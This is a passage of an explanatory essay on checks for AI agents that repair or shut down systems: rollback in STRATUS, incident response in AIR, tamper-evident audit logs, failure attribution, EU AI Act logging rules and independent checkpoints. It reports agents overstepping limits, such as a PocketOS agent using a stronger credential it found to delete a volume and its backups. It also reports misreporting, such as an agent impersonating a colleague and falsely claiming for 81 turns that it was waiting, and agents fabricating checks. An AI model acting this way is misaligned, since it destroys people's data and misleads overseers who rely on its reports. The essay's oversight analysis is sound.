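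The proof also doesn't cover changes that no agent makes. A fault can spread while the diagnosis agent is still reading logs, pushing severity past *b* even though STRATUS has changed nothing. Severity also depends on alerts, so it might not rise if old customer records were lost, and it would fall if an alert were switched off, even with nothing repaired.

STRATUS keeps a stack of earlier states so that it can undo a transaction. Before each change, it saves the affected component's state on top of the stack, and the undo agent restores the states from the top down. If a setting went from 1 to 2 and then to 3, the undo agent restores 2 first and then 1. STRATUS rejects actions that it can't reverse, or replaces them with ones that it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

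Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two sets of simulated cloud failures, using GPT-4o, which is now an old model. STRATUS solved nine of the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab (69.2 per cent), while the best other agent solved 46.2 per cent. They also removed parts of the system to find out which mattered.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved, out of 13 | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo and try again | 9 | 812 seconds |
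| Try again without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |

The results suggest that undo made repeated attempts useful. Without it, an agent starting its second attempt has to fix both the original problem and any damage from its first attempt. But the sample was small, at 13 problems, and the full version averaged more than 13 minutes per problem, during which a real service might still be down.

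On the 18 repair problems in the other set, ITBench, STRATUS solved 50 per cent, compared with 9.2 per cent for the benchmark's own agent. This result is less convincing because, in eight of the problems, STRATUS took advantage of artificial faults that disappeared when the affected programs restarted. A wrong setting or a broken disk would remain after a restart. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, notes that evidence for practices such as agent rollback comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

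### What happens when the assumptions behind STRATUS fail

The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that each transaction has a limited number of commands.

STRATUS enforces the first with a lock, but the lock applies only to its own agents. Engineers, autoscalers and Kubernetes can still change the same service. If an engineer installs a security update during a STRATUS transaction and the repair fails, the undo agent may restore the earlier version and remove the update. If the engineer's change improves the service, STRATUS may attribute the improvement to its own repair and keep that repair even though it is harmful. The AWS outage began with two programs writing to the same address records. AWS protected each update with a transaction, but the program checked that its plan was still the newest only before the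 first transaction began.

Undo is unfaithful when an action has effects outside the recorded state. Restoring a program's settings doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly undoing every possible change remains a practical problem, and that their rules may miss some destructive commands. If undo fails, the service can end up worse than *b*, and the next attempt starts from that worse state. A saved copy is also useless if the action destroys it, as seems to have happened to PocketOS's backups.

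The third assumption limits a transaction to 20 commands. Without a limit, an agent could hold the lock for hours, make the service much worse before anyone compared the scores, and leave a long list of changes to reverse. But this limit doesn't restrict the damage each command can do, and the PocketOS agent did its damage with one. A useful limit for a shutdown pipeline would also cover how long a transaction may take and how much of the system it may affect.

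### Compensation when undo is impossible

The usual way to prepare for compensation is to choose an offsetting action for each step before starting. Suppose a plant reserves a delivery lorry, charges a customer and then loses the batch. It can't undo the loss, but it can work backwards through the completed steps, refunding the customer and then cancelling the lorry. These compensating actions can fail too, so each needs a request key, a check that it worked and somebody to contact if it didn't.

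Unlike rollback, compensation leaves both the original action and the correction on record. The customer's bank statement shows a charge and a refund, and the customer has still waited for a delivery that never came. Compensation also needs information that the original action may have destroyed. Crane could rebuild bookings because other companies held payment records and emails. The same records showed that the payment service was still billing recent customers whose accounts didn't exist in the restored database. An agent that relied on the restored database might have created those accounts again and charged the customers twice.

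A compensation plan can change whether a shutdown is worth its cost. In the earlier calculation, a lost batch cost $200,000 and the threshold for a shutdown was 9.1 per cent. If the plant arranges in advance to buy the same chemical from a competitor, and this cuts the loss to $120,000, the threshold falls to 120,000 / 2,120,000, or 5.7 per cent. A confirmed diagnosis, at 8.3 per cent, would then justify stopping the compressor. This reasoning applies to losses that money can replace. A later payment doesn't offset an injury in the same way, so a plant shouldn't use compensation to justify an action that might hurt someone.

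### Responding after an AI agent has caused an incident

STRATUS reverses repairs that made a service worse. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) addresses incidents that an AI agent causes during its ordinary work. Developers write rules that specify the tool whose use activates the rule, the incident, and the response. One rule applies when the agent runs code. If the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, it must delete the copy and confirm that no other sensitive file is exposed there.

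After each step, the agent checks the relevant rules against the current state of its environment. If it finds an incident, it carries out the response and ends its original task. It then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future, a stage the paper calls eradication.

Xiao and colleagues tested AIR with GPT-5 on a coding agent, a web-browsing agent and an agent that acts in a simulated household. They report success rates above 90 per cent for detection, for containment and recovery, and for preventing a repeat. The counts below are totals across the categories in their results.

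| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 | 122 of the 122 scored |
| Household | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

The code agent's perfect recovery score covers only 7 of the 25 incident categories. Xiao and colleagues didn't score recovery in the other 18 because they considered those incidents irreversible. They include deleting sensitive files and posting them online, where AIR could only detect what had happened and try to prevent a repeat. Incidents counted as recovered if the environment was safe again, even if its earlier state wasn't restored. The household agent recovered from 13 of 15 incidents of dropping or breaking things, but cleaning up a broken cup, for example, would make a kitchen safe without repairing the cup.

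The conditions were also favourable because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that the tests contained, and judged by hand whether each response had worked. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection fell to about 85 per cent for code and 89 per cent for the browser, but was 96 per cent for the household. In all these tests, the agent that caused an incident also had to recognise it, so a misunderstanding that led to the mistake could also keep the agent from noticing it.

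AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5 per cent. If one task in 1,000 caused an incident, a 3.5 per cent rate would produce about 35 false alarms for each incident. A false alarm would end a legitimate task, and the response might delete a file that someone needed.

AIR's speed limits what it can save. After the harmful step had finished, AIR took between 7 and 12 seconds on average to recognise an incident and another 11 to 26 seconds to respond. By then, the PocketOS volume would already have been gone.

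## Can the audit log show what went wrong?

An audit log can help an investigator find the stage that went wrong, but how much it helps depends heavily on whether it includes what each stage received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent look for the decisive step in 220 failed runs of other agents. The agent found it in 30 per cent of cases with full logs, but in only 17 per cent when the researchers removed the inputs and the details of the system's set-up.

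### What the compressor log should contain

Suppose the mount of vibration sensor V1 is loose, the supervisor approves a stop, and the plant loses the batch. A useful log of this false shutdown would look like this:

| Part of the log | Entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | V1: 4.2 millimetres per second at 10:02:15; V2: not read; reactor: batch in progress |
| Versions | Detector 3.1, alarm threshold 2.3; diagnosis model 5 with instruction set 12 |
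| Detection | Score 2.4, alarm raised |
| Diagnosis | Loose mount 80%, failing bearing 20% |
| What the approver saw | "Bearing failure, compressor 4, recommend stop", shown at 10:04:10 |
| Decision | Shift supervisor approved at 10:04:22 |
| Command | Stop compressor 4, request key K-118, sent at 10:04:23 |
| Measured result | Shaft speed zero at 10:04:50; gas flow to the reactor zero at 10:04:52 |
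| Later inspection | Bearing sound, V1's mount loose |

The diagnosis model rated a loose mount four times as likely as a failing bearing, but the supervisor's screen didn't mention the loose mount. The investigator should look at the software that wrote the message on the screen. If the log contained only "bearing failure", "approved" and "stopped", the diagnosis model would seem to be at fault, and the plant might replace a model that had worked.

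The version numbers let engineers rerun the same detector on the same reading. This works less well for a language model that another company hosts, because the model may give a different answer the second time or no longer be available. The log should therefore also include the model's original output. The measured result should come from separate instruments, because the controller's own report of "stopped" is weak evidence that the equipment did stop.

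The last entry may arrive weeks later, but without it nobody can tell from the log whether the shutdown was false. *Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for software that repairs data pipelines, but doesn't test the design. The proposed record shows whether an automatic check or a person confirmed the recovery, because a system can recover by coincidence.

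If the log can't hold everything, the inputs are the last thing to cut. In the test by Chen, Wang and colleagues, removing only the inputs lowered the success rate from 30 to 19 per cent, while removing only the set-up details lowered it to 23 per cent. The agent knew the correct answer to each task, which an investigator at a plant usually won't.

### Machine records and an agent's own account

The control system that carries out a stop also records it. An agent's account of what it did, or why, is text generated by a model, and it can differ completely from the system's record. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.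 Anyone who read only those reports would blame a slow colleague, but the company's systems had recorded the changed name and the wrong recipient.

In 25 of the 95 failed runs in that study, the error began with a fabrication. Typically, an agent cited a fact or search result it had never obtained, or claimed a check it had never run. Sometimes it passed a placeholder, such as a made-up file path, to a tool, and the tool reported success. A tool's reply can therefore be wrong too, which is another reason to measure the result separately.

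An agent's explanation of its reasons is even weaker evidence. A model explaining an earlier action writes a plausible account from the text it is given, and it can't look up the calculation that produced the action. A different model could write much the same explanation from the same log, even though it took no part in the action. The question can also suggest the answer, since "Why did you ignore the rule?" assumes that the model ignored it. Reasoning that an agent wrote before acting is somewhat better evidence, because the outcome couldn't have influenced it, but it may still leave out what led to the action.

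An agent's explanations are worth keeping as leads. If the agent claims to have read sensor V2, an investigator can search the control system's records for the read request. The log should label the claim as the agent's statement and store it apart from recorded events.

### What a hash chain can prove

Anyone who can edit a log can hide a mistake. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that attackers may try to hide what they did and that an insider could switch logging off. A hash chain makes later changes to the log detectable.

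A hash function *H* turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different code, and with a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also depends on the code before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

Here e_i is the *i*th entry and h_i is its code. The chain starts from an agreed value, h_0. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

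| Entry | Text | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 Alarm, V1 reads 4.2 mm/s | H(h_0, e_1) | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:04 Supervisor approves after 12 seconds | H(7c1e, e_2) | b40a |
| 3 | 10:04 Controller stops compressor 4 | H(b40a, e_3) | 19d3 |

Suppose somebody changes "12 seconds" to "2 minutes" to make the review look more careful. The code for entry 2 should now be 52f8, so the stored b40a no longer matches. The forger can replace b40a with 52f8, but then entry 3 no longer matches and needs a new code too, say c6b7. The whole chain is then consistent again. The forgery is detectable only if someone else, such as the plant's insurer, holds a copy of the original last code, 19d3.

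If the plant sends the latest code to the insurer once an hour, a forger can still rewrite, undetected, anything logged since the last code was sent. A mismatch also doesn't show what the original entry was, so the plant needs a second copy of the log to recover it.

A hash chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the log is complete. If the system records "bearing failure" when the bearing is sound, the chain protects that false entry as well as it would a true one. If the pipeline never recorded the approval, entries 1 and 3 would form a valid chain by themselves.

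### Four ways in which logging fails

Some programs write a log entry only after an action succeeds. If such a program stops a machine but the confirmation gets lost, the machine is off but the log has no record of the command. The usual remedy, known in databases as write-ahead logging, is to record the intended action before taking it and the result afterwards. If the log shows an intended action without a result, the investigator can tell that its outcome is unknown.

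The logger may also stop along with the system it records. If it shares a power supply with the compressor's controller, a power fault can switch off both, and the log ends just before the most important moment. Deleting a cloud server can similarly delete the logs stored on it. A separate logging machine with its own power supply avoids this, provided that entries are sent to it promptly rather than held in the controller's memory. The system should also send that machine a short signal every few seconds, because otherwise a failed logger can't be distinguished from a period with no events.

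If clocks disagree, the log can show events in the wrong order. A controller whose clock is 30 seconds slow records the 10:04:23 stop command at 10:03:53, before the supervisor had seen the request. An investigator might conclude that the pipeline acted without permission. Synchronising the clocks helps, but including the approval's identifier in the command is more reliable. If the approval system creates an unpredictable identifier at the moment of approval, a command containing it must have come after the approval, whatever the clocks show.

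Finally, the log store can fill up. Some loggers then overwrite the oldest entries, which may include the start of the incident, while others discard new entries and lose the end. Faults make this more likely because they produce many alarms and retries. A store with room for 90 days of ordinary entries would fill in just over two hours if a fault multiplied the logging rate by 1,000. An attacker could also cause such a flood on purpose. Operators can reserve separate space for records of approvals and shutdown commands, which take up very little.

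### Should an action go ahead when logging has failed?

A pipeline that can't write to its log can either block the action or carry it out unrecorded. The better choice depends on how much harm a delay would do and whether anyone could undo the action.

A deletion should normally wait if the audit log is down. Keeping an unneeded storage volume for another day might cost a few dollars, while deleting the wrong one could destroy a company's customer records. Without the log, it may be impossible to find out what was on the volume or who asked for its deletion. Blocking deletions also prevents an attacker from disabling the log and then deleting data unseen.

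An emergency stop should go ahead even if the audit log can't record it. If a bearing is about to seize, blocking the stop could wreck a $2 million compressor or injure someone, and the plant would gain only a more complete record. A single fault, such as a fire in a control cabinet, could also disable both the logger and the compressor's cooling, so a rule that blocked unrecorded stops would be most likely to block one when the plant most needed it. The rule would also let an attacker prevent a shutdown by filling the log. The controller can keep the entry in its own memory and send it once the logger recovers.

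Many stops fall between these cases. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a bearing is failing but no sign that it is about to seize, the supervisor could wait a minute for the logger to restart, or have a colleague write down the time and the reason. Engineers should choose the rule for each action beforehand. Otherwise, when the disk fills up, the program will follow whatever default its programmer happened to set.

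### How well can people and models find the responsible step?

Even with a complete log, somebody has to decide which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When collection to test whether language models could do this. If correcting any one of several mistakes would have saved a run, the collection labels the earliest one as the cause.

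People find it hard to tell from a log what went wrong. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the 184 failed runs, or nearly half an hour per run, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how far their own experts agreed before discussing the cases. Agreement was 0.72 on the responsible component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

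Models did badly at first. With GPT-4o, the best method in the 2025 study identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time, and the best method for steps found the right one 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing. Newer methods do much better. The table shows how often each found the exact step without being given the correct answer to the task. People designed the agent teams in the hand-crafted runs, which can exceed 100 steps, while software assembled the teams in the generated runs, which have at most 10.

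| Method | Model | 58 hand-crafted runs | 126 generated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | none | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| Best of Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | GPT-4o | 8.8% | 16.6% |
| Bakish and colleagues, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 55.2% |
| Guo and colleagues, October 2026 | Jev | 31.0% | 54.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-4o | 32.8% | 50.0% |

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces information backwards from the final failure, picks up to four suspect steps, and has a model judge whether repairing each would have prevented the failure. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks at selected handoffs whether the receiving agent used its information correctly. On the hand-crafted runs, the three 2026 methods found 19, 18 and 17 of the 58 steps, which is too close to rank the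 methods reliably.

The layout of the log also affects how accurately a model can attribute a failure. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) turns the log into a map of which steps relied on which, and lets the model look up the original entries. With Claude Opus 5, this raised accuracy on the generated runs from 46.4 to 55.2 per cent. Merely grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised the older Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 20.6 to 48.4 per cent.

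Inserted errors are easier to find than natural ones. Guo and colleagues' method located 80.9 per cent of the errors that researchers had inserted into runs of Magentic-One, the system that produced the hand-crafted runs, but only 31.0 per cent of the system's natural failures. Run length probably explains part of the gap, since the method found only 56.1 per cent of the inserted errors in runs with more than seven agent steps. A plant that tests its investigators only on inserted faults may therefore overestimate how well they find natural ones.

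### When the label itself is doubtful

Some of the labels that Who&When treats as correct are questionable. The 25 runs that ended with an answer no agent had produced all belong to the hand-crafted set. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* counts 26 content-filter crashes among that set's 58 runs, or 45 per cent. (The abstract gives 45 per cent for the invented answers too, but 25 of 58 is 43 per cent.) In four of the 25 runs, the labels blame the orchestrator, which was in charge and was the agent that crashed. In the other 21 they blame another agent, usually the one that browsed the web. Such a label may still be right if that agent had already ruined the run, but a method can also be marked correct for blaming an agent when the program was at fault. If every log entry identified the program that wrote it, an invented final answer would be easy to spot.

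Many failures have no decisive action. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found an action that had made success impossible in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had given up. The labels for those runs mark the point where it gave up, so a rule that always named the last step matched the label 67 to 96 per cent of the time. A missed shutdown raises the same difficulty, because its log may contain hours of inaction but no wrong command.

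Investigators can also disagree for good reasons. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that people may choose different steps because they have different ideas of how the task should have gone. In the compressor case, the earliest mistake was the message that left out the loose mount. But if checking V2 was the supervisor's job, the responsible step under Chen, Wang and colleagues' definition is the supervisor's approval, because that check could still have saved the batch. To prevent another false shutdown, a plant should list both steps, since it might otherwise fix only one.

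### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help identify situations that could create a risk or amount to a substantial modification, and must help people monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply these systems, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the systems, for the logs they control.

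These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

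Whether the compressor pipeline would count as high-risk depends on its role. The Act's list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity and in critical digital infrastructure, but not chemical plants in general. Even where the Act applies, Article 12 sets out specific log fields only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention hash chains, the approver's screen or the model's uncertainty. Keeping logs for six months may also be too short for a compressor. The plant could delete the log of a shutdown before anyone inspects the bearing if it opens the machine only at its yearly overhaul.

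## Which checkpoints stop an early misjudgement, and where should they go?

According to the compressor's log, about two minutes passed between the alarm and the stop, and nobody read sensor V2 in that time. Reading it would probably have saved the batch. A second supervisor probably would not have, because the message that misled the first would have misled the second too. A checkpoint stops only the kind of failure it tests for, so operators have to choose checkpoints based on what might go wrong.

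| Checkpoint | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Second measurement from an independent source | False or faulty readings | Faults that affect both sources |
| Fixed rule on preconditions | Actions under conditions known to be unsafe | Conditions nobody foresaw |
| Waiting period | Mistakes that somebody notices in time | Mistakes nobody looks for |
| Limited first action | Most of the harm from a wrong response | Side effects of the limited action |
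| Cap on the number or scope of actions | One mistake repeated many times or spread widely | A single harmful action within the cap |
| Two-person authorisation | One person's slip or misuse | Errors in evidence that both people rely on |
| Credentials that can't perform the irreversible step | Irreversible harm by that component, whatever its reason | Harm by anyone who does hold the power |

### A second measurement: the false missile warning of 1979

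On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass attack on North America. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed on the explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter. A test scenario had entered the live warning display by mistake, and the system had automatically sent the warning to other command centres. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was simulated, so they began the alert procedure.

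Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, also received some data directly from the sensors. Within a minute they noticed that this data disagreed with NORAD's display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. The warning satellites and radars were working, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars detected nothing. By Brown's account, officials ruled the warning false less than six minutes after the first alert. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

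The satellites and radars were a good check on each other because they measured different things. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that the satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, while the radars track the missile itself. A natural heat source that causes a false alarm from a satellite is unlikely to cause one from a radar. Similarly, for the compressor, a bearing thermometer would be a more independent check than a second vibration sensor. Brown also stressed that the silent sensors were working. Their silence would have meant little if nobody had known that, just as a normal reading from V2 means little if V2 has frozen.

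*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that ten fighters took off despite the check, as did the President's airborne command post, without the President. Brown wrote that nobody raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, whereas Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's memo is closer to the events, but he wanted to reassure the President.

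One success doesn't show how reliable the check was. Officials of the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" during the false warnings of that period. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued, according to a National Security Archive summary, that a simultaneous Soviet missile test or a political crisis could have made officials react more strongly.

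Two false missile warnings in June 1980 led to an earlier check against sensor data. A faulty chip at NORAD inserted the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles. Strategic Air Command's duty officer had orders to alert the bomber crews at any sign of an attack, so the crews started their engines before anyone had compared the warning with the direct sensor data. Hart and Goldwater report that the duty officer was then told to make that comparison before alerting the crews, under most conditions. NORAD also added a display of its outgoing messages, because its staff could not see what the other command posts were receiving.

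NORAD also dealt with the source of the 1979 error. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes a separate test facility that should keep test data out of the live system. GAO later reported that the fixes for the chip, the test procedures and the facility cost more than $16 million. A second vibration sensor costs far less, but the plant also has to maintain it and decide what to do when the two readings differ.

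### When is it worth waiting for the second reading?

Suppose the diagnosis model has confirmed a failing bearing, and the probability that it is right is 8 per cent. Stopping at once has an expected cost of $184,000 (0.92 × $200,000), while ignoring the alarm has an expected cost of $160,000 (0.08 × $2 million). A third option is to run the compressor at reduced load for five minutes while somebody reads V2, and to stop it only if V2 also reads high. The expected cost of this option is

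d + (1 − p) × f × C_false + p × [q + (1 − q) × m] × C_missed

Here *d* is the value of the output lost at reduced load, say $5,000. As in the earlier example, V2 reads high for 5 per cent of loose mounts (*f*) and misses 10 per cent of failing bearings (*m*). The remaining term, *q*, is the probability that a failing bearing seizes before anyone reads V2. If the bearing is equally likely to seize in any minute and would last 100 minutes on average at reduced load, *q* is about 5 per cent. The expected cost is then about $37,000, less than a quarter of the cost of either alternative.

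The best choice changes with the probability of a fault, the possible loss and the time available:

| Probability of a fault | Loss if missed | Average time until a failing bearing seizes | Stop now | Reduce load and read V2 | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $2 million | 100 minutes | $184,000 | $37,000 | $160,000 |
| 20% | $2 million | 100 minutes | $160,000 | $71,000 | $400,000 |
| 20% | $2 million | 10 minutes | $160,000 | $195,000 | $400,000 |
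| 8% | $20 million | 100 minutes | $184,000 | $246,000 | $1.6 million |

In the third row, the fault develops so fast that about 39 per cent of failing bearings would seize during the five-minute wait, so stopping at once is cheaper. At a 20 per cent probability, waiting is cheaper only if a failing bearing would last more than about 14 minutes on average.

The last row represents a plant where a seizing compressor could injure people. There, waiting costs more than stopping, even though few bearings would seize in five minutes. Much of that cost comes from V2's misses, because a 10 per cent miss rate applied to an 8 per cent chance of losing $20 million gives an expected loss of $160,000. Waiting would cost less than stopping only if a failing bearing lasted more than about 12 hours on average.

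The calculation also depends on V2 being independent of V1. If both sensors were on the same loose mount, V2 would read high whenever V1 did. A plant that relied on V2 would then stop nearly every healthy machine five minutes later, at an expected cost of about $197,000, which is more than stopping at once would cost.

Over the million checks in the earlier example, the company's total losses would be about $61 million with V2 in place of the supervisor, compared with $63 million with the careful supervisor and $203 million with the lax one. Relative to the careful supervisor, V2 would reduce false shutdowns from 200 to 50 but increase missed faults from about 12 to 23, because V2 misses some failing bearings and others seize during the wait.

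### Limited first actions and waiting periods

Reducing the load is a limited first action. Starting the bombers' engines in June 1980 was another, because the crews could shut them down within minutes. Such an action leaves time to investigate and keeps the stronger response available.

A limited action can continue after the reason for it has gone. On 3 June 1980, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, because its launch was part of a procedure already under way. The pipeline therefore needs a way to cancel the first action as well as to start it.

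Other people and systems may also react to a precautionary response. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Carter about the 1979 alert, and the National Security Archive recounts that journalists later asked whether Soviet officers could see an American alert on their own warning systems and respond in kind. In the plant, reducing the compressor's load lowers the gas pressure, which may set off other detectors. Those detectors should be notified of the reduction, or its effects may look like further evidence of a fault.

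A waiting period helps only if a new reading arrives before it ends, or somebody notices the mistake and objects. Otherwise the same wrong action takes place later. The case for waiting periods rests mostly on incidents like the PocketOS deletion. Deletions are rarely urgent, so delaying them does little harm, but a compulsory wait before an emergency stop could destroy the compressor.

### Allowlists and caps in a self-healing design

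Fixed rules and caps are easiest to understand from an example. The design by Eshun and colleagues for repairing data pipelines contains an allowlist, a list of the only actions its agents may take. Each action has a risk level that determines who must approve it:

| Action | Risk | Condition in the sample policy |
|---|---|---|
| Retry a failed task | Low | Automatic, at most five times a day for each pipeline |
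| Reload a block of missing data | Medium | One approver, and a diagnosis confidence of at least 0.8 |
| Return to the previous software release | Medium | Approval through a reviewable code change |
| Change the structure of a database | High | The agent may only recommend it |

If no listed action fits the diagnosis, the agent can only pass the case to a person. A separate program carries out approved actions and enforces the limits, so a model that has misdiagnosed a fault can't bypass them. The daily cap exists because a wrong repair can set off new alarms, which lead to more repairs.

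The confidence requirement is the weakest rule in the example. A program can enforce the 0.8 threshold exactly, but the confidence score comes from the same model whose diagnosis the rule is meant to check. A better rule for the compressor would require a high reading from V2.

Eshun and colleagues describe their paper as "prescriptive, not empirical". They provide a single Python file that runs the whole loop as a proof of concept, but they report no measurements of how many harmful actions the limits would block or how many useful ones they would delay.

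A plant can estimate the second figure for itself. In the compressor example, the diagnosis model confirms about 2.6 faults a day across the company's 100 machines. If the pipeline could reduce the load automatically up to five times a day, and the cases arrived independently, there would be a sixth case needing a person's attention on about one day in 20. A lower cap would limit the harm from a faulty detector but would leave more real faults waiting for a person.

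Malik describes similar limits in a working system at Azure. It caps how often agents can act and how many devices they can act on at once, and it checks whether other work in progress could make an action's effects worse. It also withdraws an agent's authority to handle a type of incident if too many of its actions on such incidents fail. Malik reports that no automatic action exceeded its predicted blast radius, but he doesn't say how many actions there were, and the result proves little if the predicted radii were too large.

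Operators also need a limit on the scope of each action, and the Facebook outage of 2021 shows how much can depend on it.

### When the checker fails: Facebook in 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram went offline worldwide for most of the US working day. Facebook (2021) attributes the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that links its data centres, and mentions no AI. A command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity cut every connection in it. Facebook had a tool to audit such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one.

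An automatic response then made the outage worse. Facebook's name servers translate web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use. They also announce the routes by which the rest of the internet can reach them, and they withdraw those routes if they lose contact with the data centres, because this usually indicates a bad network connection. The rule makes sense when one site loses its connection, but this time every site lost it at once. They all withdrew their routes, and servers that were still working became unreachable.

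The outage also disabled the tools engineers needed to fix it. They lost both their normal access to the network and the separate access meant for emergencies, and many of their diagnostic tools failed because they relied on the name servers. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but strict security delayed their entry, and the routers were designed to be hard to modify. After repairing the backbone, the engineers had to restore services gradually, because a sudden surge in traffic and power use could have caused new failures. Facebook had practised such recoveries in drills, but had never simulated the loss of the whole backbone.

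In Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, the security researcher Fred Cohen argues that "no single act should have this level of consequence". He was judging from outside, since Facebook declined to add to its published account, but his argument doesn't depend on what the bug was. If the routers had blocked any command that would disconnect more than a small part of the backbone at once, the command would have failed despite the faulty audit tool. Such a limit helps only if it doesn't rely on the same software as the tool it backs up.

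An operator should also test the checker by sending it harmful commands on a system where they can do no damage, because a checker that has approved thousands of harmless commands may never have had to refuse one. The operator should then switch the checker off and confirm that commands for most actions no longer go through.

Recovery should be tested separately. If the pipeline can isolate the plant's control network, the controls for restarting the compressor must not depend on that network. Facebook still considers its strict security worth the slower recovery, and it may be right, because attacks could be more frequent or more harmful than outages like this one. But the delay should be counted as a drawback of any checkpoint that restricts access.

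### Two people, or nobody, with the power to act

Two-person authorisation works best against one person's slip or misuse. If two careful supervisors judged the compressor cases independently, they would pass 4 per cent of false cases, compared with 20 per cent for one supervisor, and 96 per cent of real cases, compared with 98. But two people who read the same message don't judge independently, and each may check less carefully because the other will look too.

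The second approval is more likely to help if the second person uses different evidence from the first. One supervisor could read the pipeline's record while the other looks at V2 or phones the technician who last worked on the mount. But the plant must have two qualified people available even at three in the morning, and a correct shutdown has to wait for the slower of them.

Restricting credentials doesn't depend on anybody's judgement being right. A diagnosis model that can read the compressor's sensors but has no account on the control system can't stop the machine, even if the model is mistaken or an attacker controls it. Operators could likewise let a cloud agent pause a server but reserve deletion for a separate account. The restriction fails if the agent can find a more powerful credential elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did, so operators need to remove such credentials from every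 file the agent can read. They also need somebody who holds the stronger credential and can be reached in an emergency.

### A safety system separate from process control

Process plants commonly use separate equipment for emergency shutdown and for running the plant. The shutdown equipment is called a safety instrumented system, and IEC 61511 is the international standard for it. The ordinary control system keeps pressure, flow and temperature near their targets. The safety system has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and moves the plant to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit. Engineers have to show that a fault in the ordinary controls won't also disable the safety system.

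The standard grades each safety function by how often it may fail when the plant needs it. For functions that rarely have to act, the lowest of the four grades allows one failure in every 10 to 100 cases, and the third allows one in every 1,000 to 10,000. Engineers have to test each function at set intervals, because a jammed valve may otherwise go unnoticed until an emergency. They also have to specify how many false shutdowns are acceptable.

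A separate trip could stop the compressor and close the reactor's feed whenever vibration exceeded 7 millimetres per second. The AI pipeline would look for problems below that limit, but could not raise the limit or switch the trip off.

A trip like this lets the pipeline wait for stronger evidence before ordering a stop. Suppose the trip saves the compressor in 90 per cent of cases where the pipeline misses a failing bearing. The average cost of a miss by the pipeline then falls from $2 million to $200,000, and the threshold for ordering a stop rises from 9.1 to 50 per cent. A confirmed diagnosis puts the probability at 8 per cent, far below the new threshold. A high reading from V2 as well would raise it to 61 per cent, enough for the pipeline to order a stop.

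The separate system adds cost and can cause false shutdowns. A loose mount on its sensor could stop the compressor just as V1's did, so engineers often use three sensors and a two-of-three vote. The fixed limit misses any fault that develops without crossing it, which is the main reason to have the AI pipeline as well.

### What the 2025 guidance says about AI and safety

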